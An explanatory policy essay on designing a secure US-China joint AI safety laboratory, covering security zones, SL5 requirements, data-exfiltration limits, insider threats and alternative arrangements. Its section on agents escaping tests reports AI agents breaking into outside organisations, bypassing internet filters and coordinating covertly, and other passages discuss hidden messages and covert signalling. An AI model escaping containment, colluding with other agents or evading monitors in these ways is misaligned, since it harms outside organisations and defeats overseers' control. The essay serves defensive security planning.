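*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) divides a secure AI facility into zones. It is a first draft from a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from the leading AI companies. *Red Zones* contain every computer with a network path to the protected models, and *Black Zones* have no such path. Inside the Red Zones, the model weights are kept in smaller, more closely guarded areas called *weight enclaves*.

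A joint-custody site could follow the same pattern. The living quarters would be a Black Zone, where staff could use their phones and the internet. The offices would be a Red Zone with its own internal network, where researchers would write code and experiment on public models. The data centre would be the enclave and hold any secret or dangerous weights. To pass from one zone to the next, people would leave their phones, watches and bags behind and go through a small room with two interlocking doors.

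The draft standard bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from Red Zones. It also requires the enclave's servers to be kept in shielded cabinets, because electronics give off faint radio signals that a spy with the right receiver can sometimes use to recover data. The cabinets must weaken these signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion.

To see how the zones would work, suppose engineers need a new version of the software that runs the chips. The draft standard calls for a separate receiving area, screening, testing and signed code. A site with two owners could add checks of its own.

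1. In a receiving room outside the offices, an American and a Chinese engineer each download the update over a separate connection. They compare the two files, and any difference suggests that someone altered one of them on the way.
2. Scanners look for malicious code and for text that could mislead an AI model that reads it. Reviewers examine anything the scanners flag.
3. Guards carry the update into the offices on a new disc. The disc never leaves again, and staff shred it after use.
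4. Engineers from each country read the changes and separately build the program from its source code. Their results should match exactly.
5. The program runs for several days on a test machine that holds only a public model.
6. Each partner adds a digital signature. The machines in the data centre refuse to run any program that lacks either one.
7. Technicians install the update on one server, watch it for a day and then install it on the rest.

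The whole process could easily take a week, and it might still fail. If spies had corrupted the software at its publisher, the two downloads would match because both would contain the same corruption. Thiergart and colleagues admit that even the best methods for detecting hostile content are not good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

A research report on its way out would go through different checks.

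1. A program in the data centre reduces the results of an experiment to a table of numbers. It sends them to the offices over a line whose hardware limits how much data can pass each day.
2. The researcher writes the report in plain text. Site software redraws the charts from the table, since an ordinary image file can conceal other data.
3. A reader from each partner looks for company secrets, dangerous instructions and strange passages that might be a code. The readers also reword some sentences at random, which would damage a message hidden in the choice of words.
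4. If both readers approve, officials from both countries unlock the one machine that can write to a removable disc.
5. Guards take the disc to the receiving room, where staff send the report. The site keeps an identical copy in case investigators need it later.

### How long a model would take to leak

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte (TB), which is a trillion bytes. Suppose a thief could use the entire outgoing allowance and nobody noticed. At 1 gigabyte (GB) a day, the model would take

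1,000 GB ÷ 1 GB a day = 1,000 days

to leave. If the site let out only 2 megabytes (MB) of reviewed text a day, it would take

1,000,000 MB ÷ 2 MB a day = 500,000 days,

or about 1,370 years.

Even 2 MB a day is a generous allowance, since a 20-page report takes up only about 0.06 MB. Two megabytes is about 330,000 words, which would take one person 22 hours to read, so each partner would need three readers working full shifts. Nobody could read a gigabyte a day, so with an allowance that large, the limit on volume would be the main protection.

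Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce this limit, so that it holds even if every other defence fails and nobody detects the theft. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed specialists for its study *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Some thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to ordinary work. A joint-custody site would lose less from these limits than a company would, because it has no customers waiting for answers.

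Limiting the volume of outgoing data protects only large secrets. A thief could halve the time needed to steal a model by storing it less precisely, at half a byte per parameter. Dangerous versions of public models are much harder to protect. A common way of retraining a model leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the changes in a separate file, which may be only 100 MB. Since anyone can download the original, a thief needs only that file, and could send it out in under three hours at a steady 1 GB a day, or in 50 days at 2 MB a day. An encryption key is even smaller and would fit on one line of a report. The site therefore can't rely on the volume limit to protect deliberately dangerous models, which are one of the better reasons for building it.

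People could also carry data out of the site. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, and someone could fill it in a few hours, so searching people matters as much as having no cable to the outside. The data centre's machines should have no usable ports, and staff could change into site clothing without pockets and go through a body scanner on the way out. Government officials would need to accept the same searches, whatever their diplomatic status. Equipment that looks harmless can also be a danger. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of the device it is plugged into.

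### What the highest security level requires

RAND's study lists 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing a password to a military takeover of the building. It defines five security levels (SL), each by the strongest attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees |
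| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups |
| SL5 | Most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states |

A joint-custody site with secret frontier weights would need SL5 because the United States and China are the most capable states, and each would have reason to want what the other had brought. Thiergart and colleagues describe the attacker at this level as equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. A $1 billion budget would be more than 20 times the cost of the small site's computers and buildings.

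SL5 requires a completely isolated network and eight independent layers of security, twice as many as SL4. Everyone who enters is supervised. The organisation must make its own software and hardware or buy them from an extremely reliable source. The hardware requirement would be difficult for partners who suspect each other's equipment. Even if an urgent fault stops the system, engineers are not allowed to plug in an outside device to find the cause.

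In 2024, RAND said that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) said that engineers could build one kind of SL5 data centre with proven technology. It would run finished models and use *data diodes*, devices that let data travel in only one direction. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency services and pilot projects, because its software is fixed and few people may enter. This design could suit researchers who only need to prompt a model and record its outputs. It is a poor fit for interpretability, where researchers keep changing their tools and need to examine the model's internals. A data diode is also a network link, so a site that used one to receive updates would no longer have a strict air gap.

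Sella Nevo, who also worked on the RAND study, writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale SL5 data centres would need tens of billions of dollars. He is describing American facilities big enough for frontier AI, and would first build small pilots that run models but don't train them. A joint site for studying existing models would be closer to one of those pilots. There is no published estimate of a pilot's cost, but the cost of guards, shielding and background checks does not fall in proportion to the number of chips.

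AI companies were a long way from SL5 in 2025. Nevo wrote that no existing facility could make full use of frontier AI systems and also defend them against a determined attack by the most capable states. In its published plan, Google DeepMind promised only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI's plan included no specific security measures for models with comparable risks. Harris and Harris said that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Much of their evidence was anonymous, so the claim is best read as a sign of how worried some people in the field were.

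Better plans existed by 2026, but they had mostly not been carried out. Thiergart and colleagues hope that companies will reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor to keep a model's memory private, and that chipmakers do not try to defend commercial chips against physical attack. In July, the American standards agency NIST published the first public draft of its own study, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026).

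It is also uncertain how much protection SL5 would provide. Some of RAND's interviewees thought SL3 would be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously delay a top-priority operation by a leading state. Few people outside the intelligence services know what such an operation can do, and those who do know can't discuss it openly.

### When a colleague may work for the other side

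RAND's analysis mostly concerns a foreign state that tries to steal model weights in secret. At a joint-custody site, the foreign state is a part-owner, and its citizens have passes to the building. Some of them may report to an intelligence service, willingly or because someone at home has pressured their families. The site's designers should assume from the first day that the staff includes spies from both countries.

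This assumption makes much of the usual advice hard to follow. Thiergart and colleagues recommend background checks, interviews with people who know the employee, and fresh screening every 13 to 18 months. They would also require some staff to report contacts with foreigners, which staff at this site would have every day. Each government could screen its own citizens, but the other would not see the files and might not trust the results. These checks are also designed to find people who are disloyal to their own country, so they would pass an intelligence officer who is loyal to it.

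Each employee should be able to do very little alone. The draft standard requires at least two approved people to be present in a Red Zone at all times. In an ordinary company, two friends may agree to break such a rule. At a joint site, the two people would come from rival countries and have strong reason to watch each other, so the rule could work better there.

A rule requiring one technician from each country would still fail if one side recruited someone from the other. If one of 20 American technicians secretly worked for China, and the site drew one American and one Chinese technician at random each day, the spy would be on duty about once every 20 working days, with nobody loyal to the United States in the data centre. If the rule required two technicians from each country, a lone spy would never be the only American present. Even two spies among the 20 would be drawn together only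 once every 190 working days on average. The larger teams would double the wage bill, which is a small expense for protecting a frontier model but hard to justify for a public one.

Sabotage by an insider may be harder to spot than theft. A researcher could quietly spoil an experiment so that a useless method for detecting deception seemed to work, and the other country might then rely on it. Guards and scanners would not catch this, because nothing forbidden would enter or leave the site. The best defence is for a second team to repeat the work without help from the first.

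### Ideas that leave in someone's head

Searches can't stop researchers from remembering what they have learned. Nobody can memorise a terabyte of weights, but some of the most valuable ideas in AI take only a few minutes to explain. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) give the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Their experts said a breakthrough like this could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

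Such ideas are very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. A laboratory that was a year behind and learned everything it had missed could therefore reach the same performance with about a third of the compute it would otherwise need. Stolen ideas are much less useful to a government without the chips and engineers to apply them, but the two partners in a joint-custody site are the countries best able to do so.

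Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the most important protection is to divide the work into compartments, as the MAGIC proposal would, so that a planted employee could betray only one part of it. For the most sensitive ideas, nobody may work in two compartments, and everyone works in approved secure places. The strictest level also includes travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. Another suggestion is to give different people slightly different false details and see which version leaks. That might catch a spy in a company, but it would be a bad idea at a joint laboratory, where each partner has to believe the other's results.

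Compartments also conflict with the purpose of a shared site. Researchers studying how a model deceives people often need to know how its makers trained it, and the strictest rules would put those subjects in separate compartments. The people consulted for the RAND report mostly agreed that such measures were costly but disagreed about whether they were worth it.

Anyone who learns the design of a deposited model will still know it when they leave, and a waiting period before their next job can only delay their use of it. Keeping secrets out of the site is more dependable. If researchers study public models, neither country loses much when they remember everything they see.

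### AI agents that got out of their tests

Several AI systems reached the real world in 2026 from tests or training that should have contained them. The best-known case is the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR, which tests AI models, investigated it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and found that the attackers belonged to a larger group of about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. The attackers seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the exercise was scored.

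Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The incidents went back to April. In September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

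These agents could reach outside systems because a route existed, and the developers relied on software and correct settings to block it. An air gap removes the route. If a researcher at an isolated site makes the same kind of mistake, the agent may attack another machine at the site, but it can't reach a company outside. The incidents are therefore good evidence for physically isolating tests of what an agent does with few restraints. They are weaker evidence for isolating research on small models that could not carry out such an attack.

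An air gap would not have stopped the agents from organising among themselves. Researchers should run risky experiments on separate groups of machines with no connection between them, and keep the records on equipment that the agents can't alter. The door locks, cooling and deletion equipment need their own networks too. Otherwise, an agent that took over the research computers might also be able to switch off the systems meant to contain it.

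An AI system could also act through people. It might hide a harmful instruction in a computer program that researchers later publish, or persuade a technician to carry something off the site. Thiergart and colleagues treat an AI system that works against its operators as another kind of insider. Many defences against spies, such as limits on outgoing data and the rule that nobody acts alone, would also work against it. They also consider whether an advanced model could send a signal by varying its chips' radio emissions, which is one reason for the shielded cabinets. But their first draft has no measures specifically for AI systems, so a joint site would have to develop some of its own.

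Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) warns in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that a sufficiently powerful model could copy its weights to outside computers before its training is complete. A site that trained its own model would therefore need every barrier in place before training began, without waiting for tests to show whether the model was dangerous.

### What isolation costs the research

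Much AI research consists of changing a few lines of code, looking at the result and trying again. The draft standard forbids this inside a weight enclave, because staff must test and sign all code before it runs. A researcher who normally tries ten ideas in a day might manage one, even if reviewers approved each program overnight. Six months at the site would then yield about as many trials as two or three weeks elsewhere.

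The site can avoid much of this delay by doing the exploratory work in the offices. Researchers could develop a method on a public model at nearly full speed, then send the finished program into the data centre for a few runs on the protected model. They would miss some discoveries that come from examining the protected model directly, and a method that failed on that model would have to go back through the queue.

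Limiting access is another drawback. Some of RAND's interviewees said that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to a few dozen or fewer, while others thought such a drastic cut unnecessary or impractical. A small joint laboratory could meet that limit more easily than a company with thousands of employees. But if the data centre ran around the clock, requiring two technicians from each country to be present at all times would take up about 20 of those places, allowing for holidays and illness, and leave fewer for researchers.

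The partners should therefore isolate experiments according to what could go wrong. Researchers can study public models in the offices with ordinary care. An agent encouraged to attack computers needs an air gap, but its weights may not need a vault. Only secret frontier models, and models that researchers have deliberately made dangerous, justify the full set of searches, signatures and guards. If the site begins with small models and open weights, it could leave out most of these measures at first, provided the builders include the shielding and the separate zones, which are very hard to add after construction.

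## Comparing the site with other arrangements

Even a site without the strictest security would need a host, a building and the consent of two governments, so planners should check whether something easier to set up would serve the same purpose. Under some alternatives, each country would keep its computers at home and let its rival inspect them. Others would stop the most dangerous work everywhere, exclude the rival, or have the two countries exchange results.

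### Inspecting each other's data centres

The most detailed alternative is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. It is a recommendation rather than a prediction, written as a year-by-year story in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and so postpone superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the plan, explains how each country would keep track of the other's chips.

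1. Only a few companies design or make advanced AI chips. Both governments order them to supply licensed customers only, and auditors from both countries check the factories.
2. The governments look for the chips that already exist. Giant data centres are hard to hide, and sales records lead to most of the rest.
3. The chips go to licensed data centres called *whitesites*, where the other country's auditors may inspect the machines and install monitoring equipment.
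4. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba continue to train models there, under a limit on capability that both governments raise together.

The forecasters think the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a more precise estimate, made with 80 per cent confidence, that a competent Chinese effort could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute. The team's median figure, before allowing for the chance of discovery, was 1.5 million H100s, or about the computing power of Colossus 2. The forecasters calculate that a hidden project would need more than ten years to give its owner a decisive advantage, but they acknowledge substantial uncertainty about such projects.

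Inspectors would need to tell whether a data centre was serving customers or training a new model. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* outlines a way to do this without trusting either country's chips. The owner declares what its machines are doing. The other country checks the declarations with devices fitted outside the chips, and with a small group of computers that can send out very little data. Inspectors could, for example, record the traffic on the network cables, pick some declared jobs at random and run them again. If they repeated one job in 1,000, an owner who had falsified 5,000 jobs would have less than a 1 per cent chance of escaping detection.

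Limiting the data speed of the cables between machines would also hinder secret training. Machines that train a large model together keep exchanging updates to its weights, while a machine that answers questions sends mostly text. A full update to a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take 28 hours to pass through a connection limited to 10 MB a second. Engineers can train with smaller and less frequent updates, so the limit would slow secret training but not prevent it.

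Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Astral Codex Ten says the monitoring technology could be ready in one to two years, and the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* expects that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. But Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that Plan A's own assessment lists core work as not started or not on track. This work includes physical inspection, honest reporting, large-scale monitoring and protection against *side channels* (accidental leaks of information through things like power use).

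Existing trials are small. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo says it is building a pilot that repeats computing jobs on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers so that a government-funded team can try to defeat it and publish the results, including the failures.

Plan A also includes safeguards in case the agreement collapses. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, project leader Daniel Kokotajlo says each country could hold kill switches for the other's new data centres. The countries could also build these centres where the other side could destroy them without attacking the owner's territory, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

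This precaution has to work because the plan lets compute keep growing while it holds back research. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates that if the deal broke down in 2033, AI systems would improve their own successors 25 times faster than they would have without the deal, and about 600 times faster if it broke down in 2040. A reply points out that chips are not the only limit on speed, since some experiments take a week however many chips there are. The multipliers are therefore probably too high, but the extra chips would still make a collapse more dangerous.

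### Whether inspection removes the need for trust

Supporters describe the deal as "trustless", meaning that each country would be safe even if the other cheated as hard as it could. Friedman disagrees. He argues that inspectors can discover whether a country has broken a rule, but that both governments must still trust the original chip declarations, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. Each must also trust the other not to use inspections for spying, and no device can give a government a reason to stay in the agreement once the balance of power has changed.

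Engineers can answer part of this. A country that builds its own monitoring devices doesn't have to trust its rival's. Kokotajlo also wants companies to publish how they train their models so that outsiders can check them, partly because he worries that auditors could be corrupt or ineffective. Neither measure deals with a change in the balance of power. Plan A seems to accept this, because Friedman says it gives the agreement a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

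Friedman's objection applies only partly to a joint-custody site. Neither partner needs to know how many chips the other has at home to do shared safety work, and a shift in the balance of power matters less when both can leave with everything they have learned. But they would still have to trust the locks and the people who settle disputes. Spying would be easier than under Plan A because foreign staff would stay for months. If the site held secret frontier weights, the objection would apply in full.

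His criticism of data centres as hostages would too. He thinks valuable, exposed computers could tempt a government to attack during a false alarm, before it lost the chance.

Friedman's strongest point is that Plan A would be attractive to Beijing and unacceptable in Washington because it would give Chinese companies access to American algorithms and time to catch up. A laboratory for public models offers China much less, but it also requires much less from the United States.

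### A verified halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, thinks governments should stop the AI race instead of slowing it. Its draft agreement appears in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the agreement, a council would enforce four main rules, for decades if necessary. The council's first members would be the United States and China.

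- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Anyone who wants to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs approval and must accept monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Nobody may do research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

The chip limit is strict enough to constrain training. At the efficiency assumed for the example site, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴. Better algorithms would weaken these limits, as they would the one in the MAGIC proposal. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after a little over four years developers could reproduce a 10²⁴ FLOP model with less than 10²² FLOP, without anyone's approval. The draft therefore restricts research as well as chips,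 although Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea.

They also admit that the agreement would give up useful technology, end the American lead and risk leaking secrets through inspections. Article X of a related treaty text, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would require the treaty's staff to protect commercial and state secrets. This might stop officials from publishing what they learn, but it is weak protection against an inspector who works for an intelligence service.

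A halt would make a joint laboratory more useful. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions only after researchers have had years of success at *alignment*, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. That research would have to happen during the halt. The draft's rules would allow it at the small site described earlier if the site's 1,024 chips were monitored and its experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model were approved.

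A halt faces much greater political obstacles than the site. Scher and colleagues say the will for a halt does not exist, and propose building up to one through transparency and confidence-building measures. The AI Futures Project considers a halt a serious option that might even be better than Plan A. Kokotajlo mainly worries that a new president could cancel a halt before anyone had solved the underlying problems.

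### Projects for allies and investors

An arrangement that leaves out the rival is much easier to agree on and would answer Belfield's objection to working with China. The Oxford blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues leaves out both superpowers. Under it, middle-sized AI countries, which they call bridge powers, would pool computers, researchers and data in a few core facilities and build their own frontier models.

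The project's proponents say the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. Their best argument is that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in other countries. But this count includes emigrants who already work for American companies, whom the project would have to persuade to move.

The partnership is meant to protect its members from dependence on American and Chinese models. It might lead other developers to take reliability more seriously, but it would also add a competitor at the frontier. It would do little to reduce American and Chinese fears of each other. Its members would still need American chips, so the US government could slow or stop the project.

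Project Spire looks more like a joint-custody site, although its purpose is almost the opposite. According to the Jerusalem Post, Michael Doran and Zineb Riboua of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research organisation, wrote in an opinion article that American and Israeli officials were discussing a secure AI base in the Negev desert. Israel would give the United States a long-term lease on the land. The base would have large computers, its own energy supply and security like an American military installation's, and the United States would own the technology developed there.

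Doran and Riboua see the base as the first in a network that would protect American technology from Chinese spies. If the project went ahead, planners could learn a good deal from it about building a secure laboratory abroad, but they would learn very little about sharing one with a rival. China would probably see the base as another reason to speed up its own AI development.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested an *open global investment* model, in which private companies would develop AGI and people and governments around the world, including rivals, could buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Bostrom thinks existing property law may be more dependable than a new international body, such as the one MacAskill proposes.

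Shares would give a rival a portion of the profits but perhaps very little control. In one of Bostrom's examples, ordinary shares carry one vote each and founders' shares carry 1,000. If such a company had 99 ordinary shares and one founder's share, a government that bought 20 ordinary shares would own a fifth of the company but have less than 2 per cent of the votes. The host could also stop the company from selling its best models abroad. Bostrom accepts that China might therefore continue with its own projects even if it had invested heavily in American ones.

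### Exchanging results without a shared building

The cheapest alternative is for separate national laboratories to exchange safety results. Friedman prefers narrow first steps of this kind, such as common tests for specific catastrophic capabilities and limited access to declared civilian data centres. Through an exchange, laboratories could also reproduce one of the site's best experiments, in which researchers search for a fault hidden in a small model.

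1. The American laboratory trains the model and writes a description of the fault. It publishes a digital fingerprint of the description, which reveals nothing but would no longer match if anyone changed the text.
2. It sends the model to the Chinese laboratory, which has a month to look for the fault.
3. The Chinese researchers send back their answer and explain how they found it.
4. The Americans release the description, and everyone checks it against the fingerprint.
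5. The laboratories swap roles.

With this method, nobody has to travel, either side can stop at any time, and the first results could arrive within months. It works because both sides hold the same file and can check the answer, so it would not work for tests on secret models.

Hardware is also difficult to test this way. If Chinese engineers announced that their compute counter had survived every attack in Beijing, Americans would wonder how hard anyone had tried to break it. The Chinese could send them a counter to attack, but the Americans might then claim a success that the Chinese could not reproduce, or keep their best attack secret so they could use it later.

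### How the arrangements compare

The table applies five tests to each arrangement. The times are rough guesses, measured from a political decision to go ahead. The joint-custody site in the table is one that studies public models.

| Arrangement | Political agreement needed | Secrets exposed | Effect on the race outside | If relations break down | First useful result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-custody site | Two governments and a host | Few, mostly about working methods and security | Little, unless its checking equipment makes a later deal possible | Work stops, and both sides keep what they have learned | One to two years |
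| Inspected national data centres (Plan A) | The United States and China, then other chip-making countries | Many, including training methods | Slows it a great deal | Each side may destroy the other's new data centres, and the race resumes with more chips | Two to four years |
| Verified halt (MIRI) | Nearly every country | Many, through inspections and interviews | Stops it, if hidden projects stay small | The race resumes | Several years |
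| Allied project | Friendly governments | Many, but only among allies | Adds a competitor or strengthens one side | Little changes, because the rival was never a member | Several years |
| Open global investment | Mostly the host government's promises | Few | Little, since rivals may keep their own projects | The host may seize a rival's shares | Partly in place already |
| Exchange between national laboratories | A modest agreement | Few, and each side chooses which | Little | The exchange stops | Months |

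Only Plan A and the halt would directly slow the race between the United States and China, and both require far more agreement than the two governments have shown. Exchange is the main alternative to the site because it has the same purpose. It is faster and cheaper and exposes less, so the site is worth building only for work that the laboratories can't do by exchanging files.

### One site or several

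The strongest argument for a shared site is that people from both countries can attack the same equipment in the same room, so neither government has to rely on the other's report. A neutral site also prevents a host laboratory from secretly arranging the test in its own favor. Plan A and the halt would both need equipment that had survived this kind of attack.

Secrecy is another reason to have only one site. Suppose each site has a 5 per cent chance of leaking its models in a given year and a 10 per cent chance of having to close. If three sites held the same secret weights and their risks were independent, the chance of a leak would rise to 14 per cent, while the chance that all three closed would fall to 0.1 per cent. A single site is therefore better for secret models. Several laboratories would be better for public models, which have little to leak, although a serious quarrel between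 the governments could close them all at once.

Concentrating research at one site has other dangers. One leadership would choose the research, and a flaw in its preferred method for detecting deception could mislead both countries. The site would also be an easy political target in any dispute, and a military target if it held anything worth seizing.

Sharing a breakthrough could be dangerous. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader proposed that Chinese officials and researchers always be present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. Another replied that if a laboratory found a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know about it and could use it in secret. This risk is a strong argument against doing capability work at a joint site, and a reason to stop safety experiments that begin to produce large gains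 in capability.

The partners could therefore rent a building for hardware tests and for work on public models, and leave the rest for later, if they ever need it.

### A one-year trial

The trial could take place in a rented university laboratory in Geneva or Singapore, with 12 researchers from each country and a director from the host country. It would need eight servers with eight H200s each. Nvidia may already sell these chips to China under licence, so they should be among the easiest to approve. The servers would use about 90 kW and cost roughly $2 million if priced like H100 servers. They could run four copies of a trillion-parameter open model, or train a billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens in about 13 hours.

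The partners would spend three months installing the equipment and agreeing on the tests. Experiments would take the next six months, and teams outside the laboratory would repeat the main results in the last three. Meanwhile, two national laboratories would run the same hidden-fault experiments by exchange, so the governments could see what the shared building added.

Before the work began, both governments would agree on the results that would justify a larger site.

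- **The compute counter catches cheating.** Each team makes 30 serious attempts to hide a training run from it, and the counter detects all 60. A counter that missed one attempt in 20 would have only about a 5 per cent chance of doing this. A cleverer attack might still succeed later, so the tests should continue after the trial.
- **The teams find hidden faults.** Each team receives 20 small models from the other, which has tossed a coin to decide whether to put a fault in each one. It should classify at least 15 correctly. Someone who guessed would manage that about one time in 50.
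- **Someone uses the results.** Each government installs the counter in at least one of its own data centres, or adopts a test from the laboratory for its own models.
- **The shared laboratory does better than the exchange.** It finds weaknesses in the equipment that the separate teams missed, or settles a disagreement that they could not.

If the trial met all four conditions, the partners could move to the small site with 1,024 chips for two or three years. They should still exclude secret frontier weights, and use the extra machines for larger public models and more realistic attacks on the monitoring equipment.

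The director should suspend work at once if anyone finds a hidden device, if a government punishes a researcher for taking part, or if an experiment makes models much more capable. The partners should end the trial early if either government replaces its scientists with officials, keeps its team away for more than two months, blocks the publication of failed tests, or demands frontier weights as a condition of staying. If exchanging files has worked as well as the site by the end of the year, they should give up the building and continue the exchange.
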